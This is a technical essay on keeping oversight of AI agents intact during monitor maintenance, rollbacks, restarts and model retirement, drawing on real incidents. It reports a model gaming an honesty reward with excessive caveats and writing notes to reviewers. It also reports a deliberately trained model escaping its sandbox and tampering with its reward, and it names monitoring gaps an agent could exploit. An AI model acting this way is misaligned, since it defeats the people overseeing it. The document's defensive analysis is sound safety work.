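Monitors that share a dependency can fail together. Sign-in logs from Microsoft Entra flowed through Azure Monitor into Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud, so when Microsoft lost logs, a customer who paid for all three security products could have had the same gap in each. A shared setting can do the same damage, as when one at Anthropic turned off both the bioweapon filters and their logs. Two monitors may also depend on the same login system, cloud region or person on call.

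Planned maintenance is easier to manage than accidental failure because engineers choose when it happens and can avoid working on both monitors at once. Avoiding overlap requires a shared calendar and someone with the authority to reject conflicting dates, even when they are convenient.

### Detecting a monitor that has stopped

A *heartbeat* is a signal that a monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the signals stop, a separate system alerts someone. Heartbeats use few resources, but networks sometimes lose them. With 1,000 monitors each sending one signal a minute, a random loss of 1% would cause 14,400 false alarms a day if every missing signal triggered one. Waiting for three missing signals in a row would reduce this to one or two a day and delay a real alarm by only two minutes.

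A heartbeat shows that the part of the monitor sending it is running, but other parts may have failed. Microsoft's deadlock affected only the logging agents' uploads, so a heartbeat from another part of the program could have continued throughout the incident.

Test events check more of the chain. A harmless test action, like the test messages proposed for classifiers, should trigger an alarm that reaches a person. Responding to these alarms takes up reviewers' time, and reviewers who learn to recognise the tests may begin to dismiss real alarms that look similar. Most tests can therefore end automatically at the alert system, with an occasional one going to the person on call. The events also have to vary. CrowdStrike's tests passed for months because none used the faulty input.

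Test events are good at detecting a complete failure but can miss a partial one. If a pipeline loses 1% of its records at random, an engineer needs about 300 test events for a 95% chance that at least one disappears. *Reconciliation*, which compares the number of actions with the number of records, detects small losses more easily. If the software that runs an agent's commands counts 200,000 actions in a day and the log store contains 198,000 records, then 2,000 records are missing, even if every heartbeat arrived.

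Microsoft could have detected the log loss in its Trusted Signing service by comparing the signatures it had issued with those in the log. The loss reduced the recorded number of signatures so much that the company undercharged customers.

Engineers have to build and maintain a second counter outside the logging system, or the same fault may affect both the count of actions and the count of records. They also have to allow for records that arrive late and for duplicates that hide losses. Numbering every action keeps duplicates from hiding losses and identifies the missing records. Matching totals still don't prove that the records are complete, because an entry may lack an important field, such as whether a sign-in succeeded.

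### Keeping coverage during planned work

The safest way to replace a monitor is to run the old and new versions together until the new one has caught the same test events as the old one and its number of records matches the number of actions. This roughly doubles the computing needed during the overlap and gives reviewers duplicate alarms. The overlap also needs a deadline, because some people will otherwise keep using the old version indefinitely.

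Microsoft retired an older logging agent in August 2024 but planned to keep its supporting systems running until March 2026. Neowin's *Final warning* reports that the company scheduled a 12-hour pause in uploads on 26 January 2026 to warn customers who still used the agent. Records that the agent saved during the pause would be permanently lost, according to Windows Report's *Azure Monitor Alert*. Losing 12 hours of records after a warning is better than discovering in March that all logging has stopped. A customer running AI agents could have paused them for those 12 hours.

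Even a short upgrade to monitoring software can leave a machine unmonitored. In 2025 the consultancy Aon reported that a widely used security program could remain inactive after an interrupted upgrade, and the program's maker advised customers to require central approval for upgrades.

If maintenance unavoidably reduces monitoring coverage, the company can restrict its agents' permissions until the maintenance is finished. An agent might still read files and draft changes but lose the ability to delete data, use sensitive credentials, contact outside systems or start other agents. This delays some work, and employees will probably ask for exceptions. Scheduling maintenance for quiet hours helps, as long as the agents can't use the schedule to predict when monitoring will be weak.

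Reducing an agent's permissions while its monitor is down, and restoring them later, depends on someone remembering to do it. A more reliable method is to grant the wider permissions only while the monitor is sending heartbeats and passing its test events, so that they lapse automatically when it stops. After a restart, the same rule makes agents wait for their monitors before regaining those permissions. The main drawback is that a fault in the heartbeat system can stop useful work even when the monitor is running properly. Engineers will then be tempted to switch the rule off, so any override should expire within hours and leave a record outside the monitoring system.

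## Rollback and restart

When a new version fails, or an upgrade leaves agents unmonitored, the quickest fix is often to return to a state that worked. Engineers use *rollback* for three different operations, each of which restores some parts of a system to an earlier state and leaves the others as they are.

| Operation | What goes back | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding recent training | The model's weights | The tasks and rewards that taught the unwanted behaviour |
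| Reinstalling an earlier version of a live service | Code, prompts or weights | Data, settings and requests meant for the newer version |
| Restoring a machine or agent from a saved copy | Files, memory, accounts and unfinished work | The outside world, including anything an attacker has learned |

A restart changes less than a rollback because the same programs stop and start. But they may start in a different order, so an agent can begin working before its monitor is ready.

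### Three days of discarded training

In February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training and went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviors. It changed the training environments (the tasks and the programs that score them) before resuming.

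Changing the environments was probably as important as the rollback. With the same tasks and rewards, the model could have relearned the same habits within another three days.

The rollback discarded little training because staff noticed the problem early. Each training update builds on the ones before it, so an engineer can't remove one bad lesson a month later and keep everything the model has learned since. Anthropic detected only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to cheat on its rewards.

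Rolling back a model whenever a monitor finds a problem carries its own risk. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning) warns that selecting against observed cheating may just push a model towards cheating that is harder to see.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 training runs would teach a model to cheat, and that a monitor catches 80% of those. Then 60 runs are clean, 32 are caught and 8 cheat unnoticed. A developer who rolls back and retrains until the monitor finds nothing ends up with one of the 68 runs that pass, so the chance of a cheating model is 8/68, or about 12%. If better environments halve the number of cheating runs, the chance falls to 4/84, or about 5%. But if the changes also make cheating subtler, so that the monitor catches only 40% of the cheating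 runs, the chance is 12/92, or about 13%. That is slightly worse than before the changes, even though the monitor flags only 8 runs instead of 32.

A partial remedy is to reserve some tests for the final model and not use them when deciding whether to roll back. The discarded checkpoints are also worth keeping under restricted access, because they are real examples of the fault and can be used to test the next monitor.

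By April the problem affected more than one run. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and it found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. The company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before another training run could use it. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

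Anthropic also tested the effect of such environments by deliberately training a model on 80 real ones that allowed cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the public models that Anthropic put through the same simulations misbehaved as badly. Training only on flawed environments is an extreme case, so the experiment doesn't show what three days of flawed training would have done to Mythos Preview, but it does suggest that discarding them was worthwhile.

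After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review, and others pending a new version of a classifier. Tying each restart to a condition is better than setting a date, because the repair may not be finished by that date.

### What an earlier version brings back

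Rolling back a live service is quicker than retraining a model, though OpenAI still took about a day to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update. But a rollback also removes every fix made since the earlier version.

Suppose a company releases version 8 of an agent on Monday and returns to version 7 on Friday. Version 7 still has the security flaw that an engineer fixed on Tuesday. Its old settings may restore access for a contractor who lost it on Wednesday. It may write logs in a format that a monitor added on Thursday can't read, and it may be unable to open the files that version 8 saved during the week. Of these problems, only the failure to open files is likely to produce an error message. Staff may see that the complaints that prompted the rollback have stopped and conclude that it worked.

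A mismatch of this kind worsened one of the best-documented software failures. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in SMARS, its system for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the error back nine years.

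In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, engineers moved the function that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether the feature still worked. In July 2012, Knight wrote code for a new trading programme and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. It installed the new code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

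When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and it eventually lost roughly $450 million.

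Undoing the latest change usually helps, but it failed at Knight because the company reverted the code and not the orders the code was processing. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the damage whatever the cause, but the SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to do that. A rollback plan should therefore start with a way to stop the system and state who can use it and when.

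Knight also had warnings. Between about 8:01 and the opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Its main risk-monitoring tool relied on a person watching a screen that didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC suggests the simpler control of comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. After a rollback, an AI company could similarly compare the number of actions its agents take with the number of tasks people have given them.

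### Restoring a machine from a saved copy

Restoring a whole machine undoes more than reinstalling one program does. *When Virtual is Harder than Real* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2005) argues that virtual machines break an assumption behind much of computer security, that a machine's history only moves forward. An ordinary computer accumulates patches and other changes in a single sequence. A virtual machine can be handled like a file, so an administrator can return it to last month's state or start several copies from the same point, and its history can branch.

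Restoring a machine can bring back a patched flaw, a disabled account, a retired encryption key, or removed malware. Attackers still have whatever they learned before the restoration. Someone who saw a one-time password, for example, may be able to use it again because the restored machine has no record of its use.

Many security methods need a new random number each time they run. If an administrator saves a machine just after it has generated one and later restores it, the machine may use the same number twice. With some signature schemes, two signatures that share a random number are enough to reveal the secret signing key.

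Garfinkel and Rosenblum's main remedy is to keep security information, such as accounts and firewall rules, in storage that a restoration doesn't change. The software underneath the virtual machine should also supply fresh random numbers and notify the machine after a restart, so that it can replace its keys. Storing security information separately requires some redesign. As Pfaff, Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out in *Virtualization Aware File Systems* (2006), ordinary virtual disks can only be rolled back as a whole, so an administrator who restores yesterday's documents also restores yesterday's security settings.

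An AI agent's saved session may hold its conversation, notes, files and credentials. If it also holds the list of what the agent may do, restoring the session restores any permission that someone has withdrawn since the save. A separate service that checks each request against the current list avoids this, but the agent then has to stop whenever that service is down. A copy of the logs also needs to be kept outside the agent's machine, because restoring the machine may otherwise erase the record of the fault that made the restoration necessary.

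### A minimum version that only rises

One way to prevent a rollback from reviving old flaws is to refuse any version below a certain number. Android phones do this at start-up, using a mechanism described in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*. The project's *Use Verified Boot* explains that even if the update process is completely secure, an attacker who gains temporary control of a phone could otherwise install an older, more vulnerable version of the system and exploit it.

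1. The developer gives each release a security number, which goes up as the developer finds and fixes flaws, and signs the number together with the software.
2. The phone keeps a minimum number in tamper-evident storage, where the start-up software can detect any interference.
3. At each start, the phone compares the release's number with the minimum and refuses the release if its number is lower.
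4. Over time the phone raises the minimum, and it never accepts a lower one.

A phone may hold two copies of its system so that it can fall back on one if the other fails. It starts a copy only if every part's number reaches the minimum for that part. In the project's example, copy A has the numbers 42 and 101 for two of its parts, and copy B has 43 and 103. The phone can start either copy while the minimums are 42 and 101, but it refuses copy A once they rise to 43 and 103. It would then also refuse a mixture with 43 and 101.

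Raising the minimum version protects the phone from old flaws but prevents a return to an older version if the new one is faulty. Copperhead, which develops a security-focused version of Android, reports that manufacturers are reluctant to raise the minimum in the earliest stage of start-up, possibly because they want to keep testing older releases. An AI company has a stronger reason to hesitate, because it might need to restore last week's version at short notice.

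Much of this conflict disappears if the security number rises only when a release fixes something serious. Suppose releases 1 and 2 have security number 5, and releases 3 and 4 have number 6 because release 3 fixed a dangerous flaw. With the minimum at 6, engineers can still go from release 4 back to release 3. If both are faulty, they have no working release to return to. To prepare for that, the company can add the security fix to release 2, give the result security number 6 and test it before raising the minimum. This means maintaining an extra version that it will probably never use, which seems worthwhile for a large service.

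If there is no safe version to return to, the company can switch the service off or run the old version with tight limits, such as no access to outside systems. Running the old version requires an exception to the rule, which two people should have to approve and which should expire within hours. The company must store the minimum outside anything that engineers might restore, because restoring a backup from March would also restore the minimum that applied in March.

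An AI service could have separate minimum versions for the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers and the permission rules. Engineers could then return to last month's weights while keeping this week's classifiers. However, nobody may have tested that combination, and a classifier that reads the model's embeddings may not work with the older weights. Companies should test the most likely fallback combinations before they need them.

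### Checking in advance that a rollback will work

*Governed Capability Evolution*, the 2026 proposal for robots and other embodied agents, would make the ability to go back a condition of going forward. Before a new version takes over, the system checks four kinds of compatibility:

- interface, meaning that existing software can still call the new version
- policy, meaning that the current rules still constrain it
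- behaviour, meaning that it doesn't act in new and undesirable ways
- recovery, meaning that the system can still stop it safely and return to the old version

The researchers tested the scheme on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They ran six rounds of upgrades, some of them deliberately faulty, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

| Result in the final round | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Upgrades after checks |
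|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety gain is large, but the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that checked upgrades keep most of the performance benefit. Immediate upgrades added 7.4 points to the success rate, while checked upgrades added 1.9, about a quarter as much. Results varied enough between runs that the true share could be much higher or lower.

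In a separate experiment, the researchers disturbed the arm's sensors, motors and surroundings after an upgrade and then triggered a rollback. The rollback restored a safe, working state in only 79.6% of attempts, even though the simulation was built to test rollback. Without the recovery check, the success rate fell to 58.3%, although the researchers calculated that figure from recorded data instead of running the experiment again. When they reran two other variants, the results were within two percentage points of their calculations.

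The initial screening blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 harmless ones. That is encouraging, but the researchers had built the faults around the same four categories as the checks, and real faults won't match them as neatly. It would be unwise to rely on the 79.6% figure for other systems. The result does support rehearsing a rollback before release and having an off switch in case the rollback fails.

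### Starting the monitor before the agent

Restarts often come without warning. On 20 October 2026, a power failure at a Google Cloud data centre in the europe-west2 region made the workloads in one zone unavailable, and they had to restart elsewhere. After such a failure, many programs start at once, and the small ones are ready first. Suppose an agent takes 5 seconds to start, while its monitor takes 90 because it has to load a model of its own. If the agent takes 20 actions a minute, it will take about 28 before the monitor is ready. A company that restarted 1,000 such agents together would have about 28,000 unmonitored actions.

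The agent can wait to start until a *readiness check*, such as a test event, shows that the monitor works. Waiting only for the monitor to start is not enough, because it may still be loading its rules or have no connection to the place where it sends alarms.

Loading the agent early is fine if it can't act. ROS 2, widely used robot software that was also part of the simulated arm's set-up, has separate "inactive" and "active" states for this purpose. Engineers can bring an agent to the inactive state while the monitor loads and activate it once the monitor has loaded, so waiting for the monitor adds little to the start-up time.

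A strict startup order can also prevent a system from restarting. If the monitor needs the login service, the login service is broken, and the only tool for repairing it is an agent that must wait for the monitor, then neither the monitor nor the agent will start. Engineers can find such loops by rehearsing a start from a full shutdown. If the monitor isn't ready after a set time, such as ten minutes, the system should alert a person rather than start the agent without the monitor.

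Readiness checks should cover data as well as programs. In October 2011, Knight Capital ran a weekend disaster-recovery drill with test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million, ten months before its much larger loss. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist but, according to the SEC, did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

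### Measured boot

Someone who was not watching a machine start may still want proof of what it loaded and in what order. *Measured boot* provides this, and it supplies the hardware record behind attestation. Zimmerman (2018), in *Virtual Trusted Platform Module for Shielded VMs*, explains how it works. A protected chip, or a software version of one, contains a register that programs cannot simply overwrite. They can only extend it:

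$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and ∥ means joining two values end to end. The software already running measures each new component before it starts, so a malicious component can't prevent its own measurement.

For a system that loads a monitor, then its permission rules, then an agent, the register goes through three values:

$$R_1 = H(0 \,\|\, H(\text{monitor})), \quad R_2 = H(R_1 \,\|\, H(\text{rules})), \quad R_3 = H(R_2 \,\|\, H(\text{agent}))$$

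In a simplified example, the three components have the two-digit hashes 12, 45 and 78, and the register starts at 00. Each extension joins the register's value to the component's hash, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder as the register's new value.

1. The monitor gives 0012, and the remainder is 12.
2. The rules give 1245, and the remainder is 81.
3. The agent gives 8178, and the remainder is 30.

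An inspector who expects 30 will notice any of the following changes.

| What the machine loaded | Register after each step | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, rules, agent | 12, 81, 30 | 30 |
| Agent, monitor, rules | 78, 52, 07 | 07 |
| An old monitor with hash 13, rules, agent | 13, 84, 39 | 39 |
| Rules, agent, with no monitor | 45, 19 | 19 |

With only 97 possible results, different sequences would often give the same value by accident. Real systems typically use a hash with 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which makes a match between different sequences practically impossible.

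An inspector can tell from the final value that something differs, but needs a log of the individual measurements to find out what. One example is the log that systemd, the program that starts services on many Linux machines, keeps alongside the register.

The chip can also *seal* a secret, which means releasing it only when the register has a particular value. Companies commonly seal disk keys this way. An AI company could seal an agent's credentials so the agent gets them only on a machine that has loaded the right monitor and rules. This would be more reliable than trusting every start-up script to follow the right order.

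Someone has to decide which values to accept. Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview* describes a system that uses a machine's first start as the baseline for checking later ones. After a planned update, the customer makes the new measurements the baseline. If the change was unexpected, Google advises stopping the machine and investigating. This works only if the first start was sound and staff don't approve every mismatch out of habit. An older version produces a value that was once correct, so the company also has to remove outdated values from its list of accepted values, just as it would raise a minimum version number.

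Measured boot records what software a machine loaded, but doesn't show whether that software still works. If the monitor crashes a minute later, the register stays the same. Heartbeats and test events therefore have to be used to check the monitor once the machine is running.

### Google Cloud's recovery in June 2025

Starting all programs together can overload whatever they depend on, even when they start in the right order. This delayed Google Cloud's recovery from a worldwide outage on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

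The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota. Google had added a feature to it on 29 May and released it region by region. But the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, so the gradual release never tested it. On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. The policy spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control began to crash everywhere.

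Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty feature within 40. Smaller regions recovered soon afterwards, but the large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. So many copies of Service Control were restarting there that they overloaded the database they read their policies from. Google had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

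The copies lacked *randomised exponential backoff*, in which a program that fails to connect waits for a random time before trying again and doubles the maximum wait after each failure. Google did not publish the number of copies, so the figures in this example are invented. If 6,000 programs contact a database that can serve 100 a second, the last one waits a minute. Programs that time out after ten seconds and retry add to the queue, and the database may never catch up. If the programs spread their first attempts randomly over two minutes, the database receives about 50 a second, half of what it can serve.

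Recovery can overload monitors in the same way. Suppose a monitor can review 1,200 records a minute and normally receives 1,000. If it is down for two hours while records accumulate in storage, it restarts with 120,000 waiting. It has spare capacity for only 200 a minute, so it needs ten hours to catch up. If it reads the oldest records first, an alarm about a new action will at first arrive 100 minutes late. Reading new records first avoids that delay, and running the agents at half speed cuts the catch-up time to about three hours.

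After Google's outage, the software platform GitLab still had a queue of automated jobs to work through when most regions had recovered, according to its *Incident Review*. Security monitoring may also have suffered. The security company Cyderes warned in a notice, copied in Pingoru's *Cyderes incident* (2025), that data from nearly three hours of the outage might need reloading.

Some customers couldn't see the outage in their own monitoring because they ran it on Google Cloud. Google's public status page was also down, and the first report appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Google has promised to keep its monitoring and communications working during cloud outages, and to use randomised backoff throughout its systems.

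It also plans to make Service Control fail open. That is clearly right for a quota check, since the worst result is that a customer uses too much for an hour, but it would be a mistake for a permission check. An AI company that copies this remedy should first separate the checks that save money from those that prevent harm.

### What an agent needs before it resumes

Agents will probably pause and resume more often as companies add automatic stops. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pause the activity if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Such a pause does little good if the agent later resumes from its saved state as though nothing had happened.

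For example, an agent might have permission to tidy up a company's databases. On Friday a manager approves deleting an old one, but the agent's machine fails before the agent can act. Over the weekend a colleague moves customer records into that database, the security team revokes the agent's permission to delete anything, and the manager messages the agent to wait. On Monday an engineer restores the agent from Friday's copy, which contains the approval but no record of the three later events.

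The agent should therefore restart with read-only permissions. The software around it can discard the saved credentials and request new, short-lived ones from the service that holds the current rules. Any agents it had started need the same treatment, since they may have kept running or restarted separately with their own credentials.

Next, before the agent plans anything, the software should deliver every message that arrived during the pause, starting with any orders to stop. It should also reload the current system prompt and safety rules, because the saved copies may be out of date. The agent needs its own history too, including its earlier reasoning, which the Claude Code caching bug removed. Without that reasoning, it might undo a precaution whose purpose it no longer knows.

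An approval covers an action in particular circumstances, so it should lapse if those circumstances change. The software can store each approval with a description of what the manager saw, such as the database's size and the date of its last change. If the database no longer matches that description, the agent has to ask again. Unanswered requests should also go back to the manager with the new facts, since the manager may not answer Friday's request until Monday afternoon.

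The agent also has to find out which of its actions took effect. A machine may fail after the agent sends a payment but before the payment is recorded, and the restored agent would then pay twice. If every action has a unique number, the agent can check with the bank whether it has already processed that number. Many systems offer no such check. In those cases, a person should find out whether an irreversible action took effect before the agent repeats it.

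An agent that was down for 30 seconds can safely go on editing a draft without new approval if the rules haven't changed. After a restart, new approval is worth the interruption for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and for any action whose approval is more than, say, a day old.

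## Retired models, accounts and keys that still work

Retirement is probably the transition that companies watch least. After a restart, people are waiting to use the system and will notice if something is wrong. By the time a company retires a system, its users and most of the engineers who understood it have moved to the replacement. Someone switches off its alerts because the idle system would otherwise trigger alarms about missing heartbeats. Its accounts and permissions often remain, because removing an old account may break a forgotten program and quickly draw complaints, while leaving it in place will probably go unnoticed.

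Retiring an AI model means ending several things together:

- endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach the model, including those on other companies' clouds
- aliases, general names that point to a particular version and can outlive it
- credentials, such as accounts, access keys and permissions that staff created for the model or its tests
- stored weights, including copies in backups and on research clusters
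- fine-tuned copies, which a search for the original's hash won't find because their hashes differ
- data feeds, such as a job that copies new customer records into the old model's document index

Monitoring should continue after the models, accounts and keys are retired, when unexpected use is easier to detect. If an endpoint receives 10,000 requests a day, nobody will notice 50 more. Once the endpoint has closed, any request is either a mistake or an attack, so the alert can be very sensitive without causing many false alarms. The monitor should stay on for months, because a job that runs once a quarter has only about a one-in-three chance of running during a 30-day watch.

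### Storm-0558 and a signing key from 2016

When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft issues a *token*, a digitally signed pass that its other services accept. Anyone with the signing key can make tokens for other people's accounts. In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a signing key from 2016 to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation.

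Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, 26 months before the attack. Its system for consumer accounts was more than 20 years old, and staff rarely replaced its keys, and did so by hand. In 2021 the company linked a major cloud outage to this manual process and stopped replacing the keys. It had already automated key replacement for business accounts and meant to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so by 2023. The responsible teams received no alerts about the age of active keys.

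Pausing a process that had just contributed to a major outage was reasonable for a few weeks. But the pause had no end date, and without an alert on the age of keys, nothing prompted anyone to return to the problem.

The old key was meant to work only for consumer accounts, but a year after its planned retirement it could also open business email. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that in 2018 the company began to publish information about consumer and business keys in one place. Its email system started to use this shared source in 2022. The developers assumed that a software library would check which kind of key had signed a token, but the library did not.

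The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team detected unusual access to the department's email on 15 June 2023, and the next day an alert rule its analysts had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The rule relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had that licence, and Microsoft had not collected the log for customers without it, so the Commerce Department, for example, could not look back at what the group had done in its mailboxes.

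Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that the group was forging tokens. It invalidated the key in late June. After that, any token signed with the key had to be a forgery, which helped Microsoft trace the group's activity.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that a crash in April 2021 had left the key in a *crash dump*, a copy of a failed program's memory, and that staff had moved the dump to a less protected network, where the group probably found it. On 12 March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account, because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It still thinks that operational errors let the key out of its secure environment. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft knew soon after publishing the original account that it was inaccurate.

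Microsoft had no logs showing the theft, which it attributed to limits on how long it keeps them. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies keep records of access to a key for as long as the key is active and at least two years after it expires. Under that rule, Microsoft would have kept the records for this key from 2016 until June 2025.

The board also recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. A thief would then have about a month to use a stolen key, as long as services stopped accepting each old key once it was replaced. Google also records many of the credentials it issues in a database, so a forged one has no matching record. This can expose a forgery even while the stolen key is still valid, but the board notes that it doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's sign-in system.

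### Midnight Blizzard and an old test account

Five months later, a different group entered Microsoft's systems through an account that was probably no longer needed. The US and UK governments attribute this group, Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023 it guessed the password of the account, which was in an old test *tenant*, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) says the account did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

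The group then found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to reach employees' email. Microsoft (2024) reported that the group read a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff. Midnight Blizzard seems to have been looking at first for what Microsoft knew about the group.

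The group got in through a weak sign-in, but the leftover permission probably did more damage. If Microsoft had removed the application's corporate access when testing ended, the intruders might have found little beyond an old test area.

Microsoft's security team detected this attack on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. Investigators found traces of it in audit logs and in records of programs requesting email. Lists of suspicious internet addresses would have been little help, because the group routed its traffic through a large and changing set of home connections.

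Microsoft said in its first announcement that it had no evidence the group had reached its source code. By 8 March, it had found that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems (Redmond Channel Partner, 2024). It still had no evidence of a breach in its customer-facing systems.

Microsoft pointed out that if the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would require stronger sign-in protection. That policy would not have helped in 2023, because it applies only to new accounts. Microsoft therefore promised to apply its current standards to its old systems, even where this disrupted its own work.

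Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company had removed 6.3 million tenants, moved the signing keys for both kinds of account into protected hardware that replaces them automatically, and begun to adopt a two-year minimum for keeping security logs. *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company had also shut down 1.4 million unused applications by July 2026. These totals do not show how many old tenants and applications remain. Microsoft now advises customers to list and classify every tenant, and has concluded from its own experience that checks have to be continuous.

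Setting an end date when creating an account takes much less work than finding and closing the account later. AI developers create many temporary accounts, keys and test environments for evaluations, and their agents may create more. Each of these should expire unless a named person renews it, as should exemptions from safeguards.

### Retirement dates that differ between hosts

Abraham and Bucknall give exact dates for the two models that Amazon's Bedrock listed for months after their developers had retired them.

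| Model | Retired by its developer | Last date on Bedrock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 143 days |
| Cohere's command-r-03-2024 | 15 September 2025 | 19 August 2026 | 338 days |

Both Bedrock dates were still in the future when the study appeared, so they show when Amazon planned to switch the models off, not necessarily when it did.

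When a host keeps a model running after its developer retires it, customers get more time to test a replacement. But this weakens oversight if the developer stops looking for new weaknesses on its own retirement date and the host assumes that work is continuing. Someone who finds a new way around the model's refusals may then report it to a company that no longer maintains the model. The developer and the host should agree on who tests the model, updates its classifiers and answers reports until the last copy stops running. The developer's retirement notice should also give the end date at every host.

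A name can also outlast the model it referred to. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" stayed available for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. The hosting company Groq automatically sends some requests for older Llama models to newer versions. This keeps customers' programs running, but a customer who tested the old model may not realise it has been replaced.

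An automatic redirect is probably fine for a casual chatbot, but an error message is better for an application whose safety depends on tests of a particular version, because it forces someone to choose and test a replacement. Some weeks before retiring a model, a host can switch it off for an hour or two so that customers who missed the notice find out while they still have time to act. Microsoft similarly paused uploads before it retired a logging agent.

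### Abandoned model names

Sometimes a stranger can take over a retired name. Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher's account name followed by the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) warned in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when someone deleted an account, its name became available again. A new owner could then publish a different and possibly malicious model under the old name, and programs that fetched the model by name alone would download the new one.

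After an ordinary deletion, users get an error message. The risk is harder to see when a company moves its models to a new account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, so programs keep working and users have no obvious reason to update them. If someone else registers the old account name, the redirect can stop and those programs can load the newcomer's model instead.

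Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects and in model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them.

These names go unnoticed partly because developers keep poor track of the models they use. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) finds that people who work with pre-trained models rarely track them as systematically as programmers do other software components, and that the tools for tracing a model's origins are less mature than those for other software.

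A name that disappears and returns is usually harmless, at least in one registry of tools for AI agents. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recorded 764 names that vanished and came back over 89 days, about 4% of the total. The great majority returned with exactly the same content, which suggests brief technical faults. The study compared hashes of the content and could not detect whether a name had changed owner. It also covered tools rather than models, so it gives only a rough idea of how often abandoned model names cause trouble.

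Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific version of a model using its hash. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that users keep a checked copy in storage they control and search their code for old model names, including in default settings and comments. Hugging Face could protect all users by never letting anyone reuse the name of a deleted account that had published models. Some good names would become permanently unavailable, but that seems a minor drawback.

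### Deleting or preserving old weights

A company can revoke old access keys because nobody needs them for research, but it may have reasons to keep old weights. Researchers may want to study how models change between generations or repeat a published experiment. Investigators may need a model long after its retirement, because incidents can go unnoticed for months and they can't rerun a deleted model. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A company may also need an old version to roll back to.

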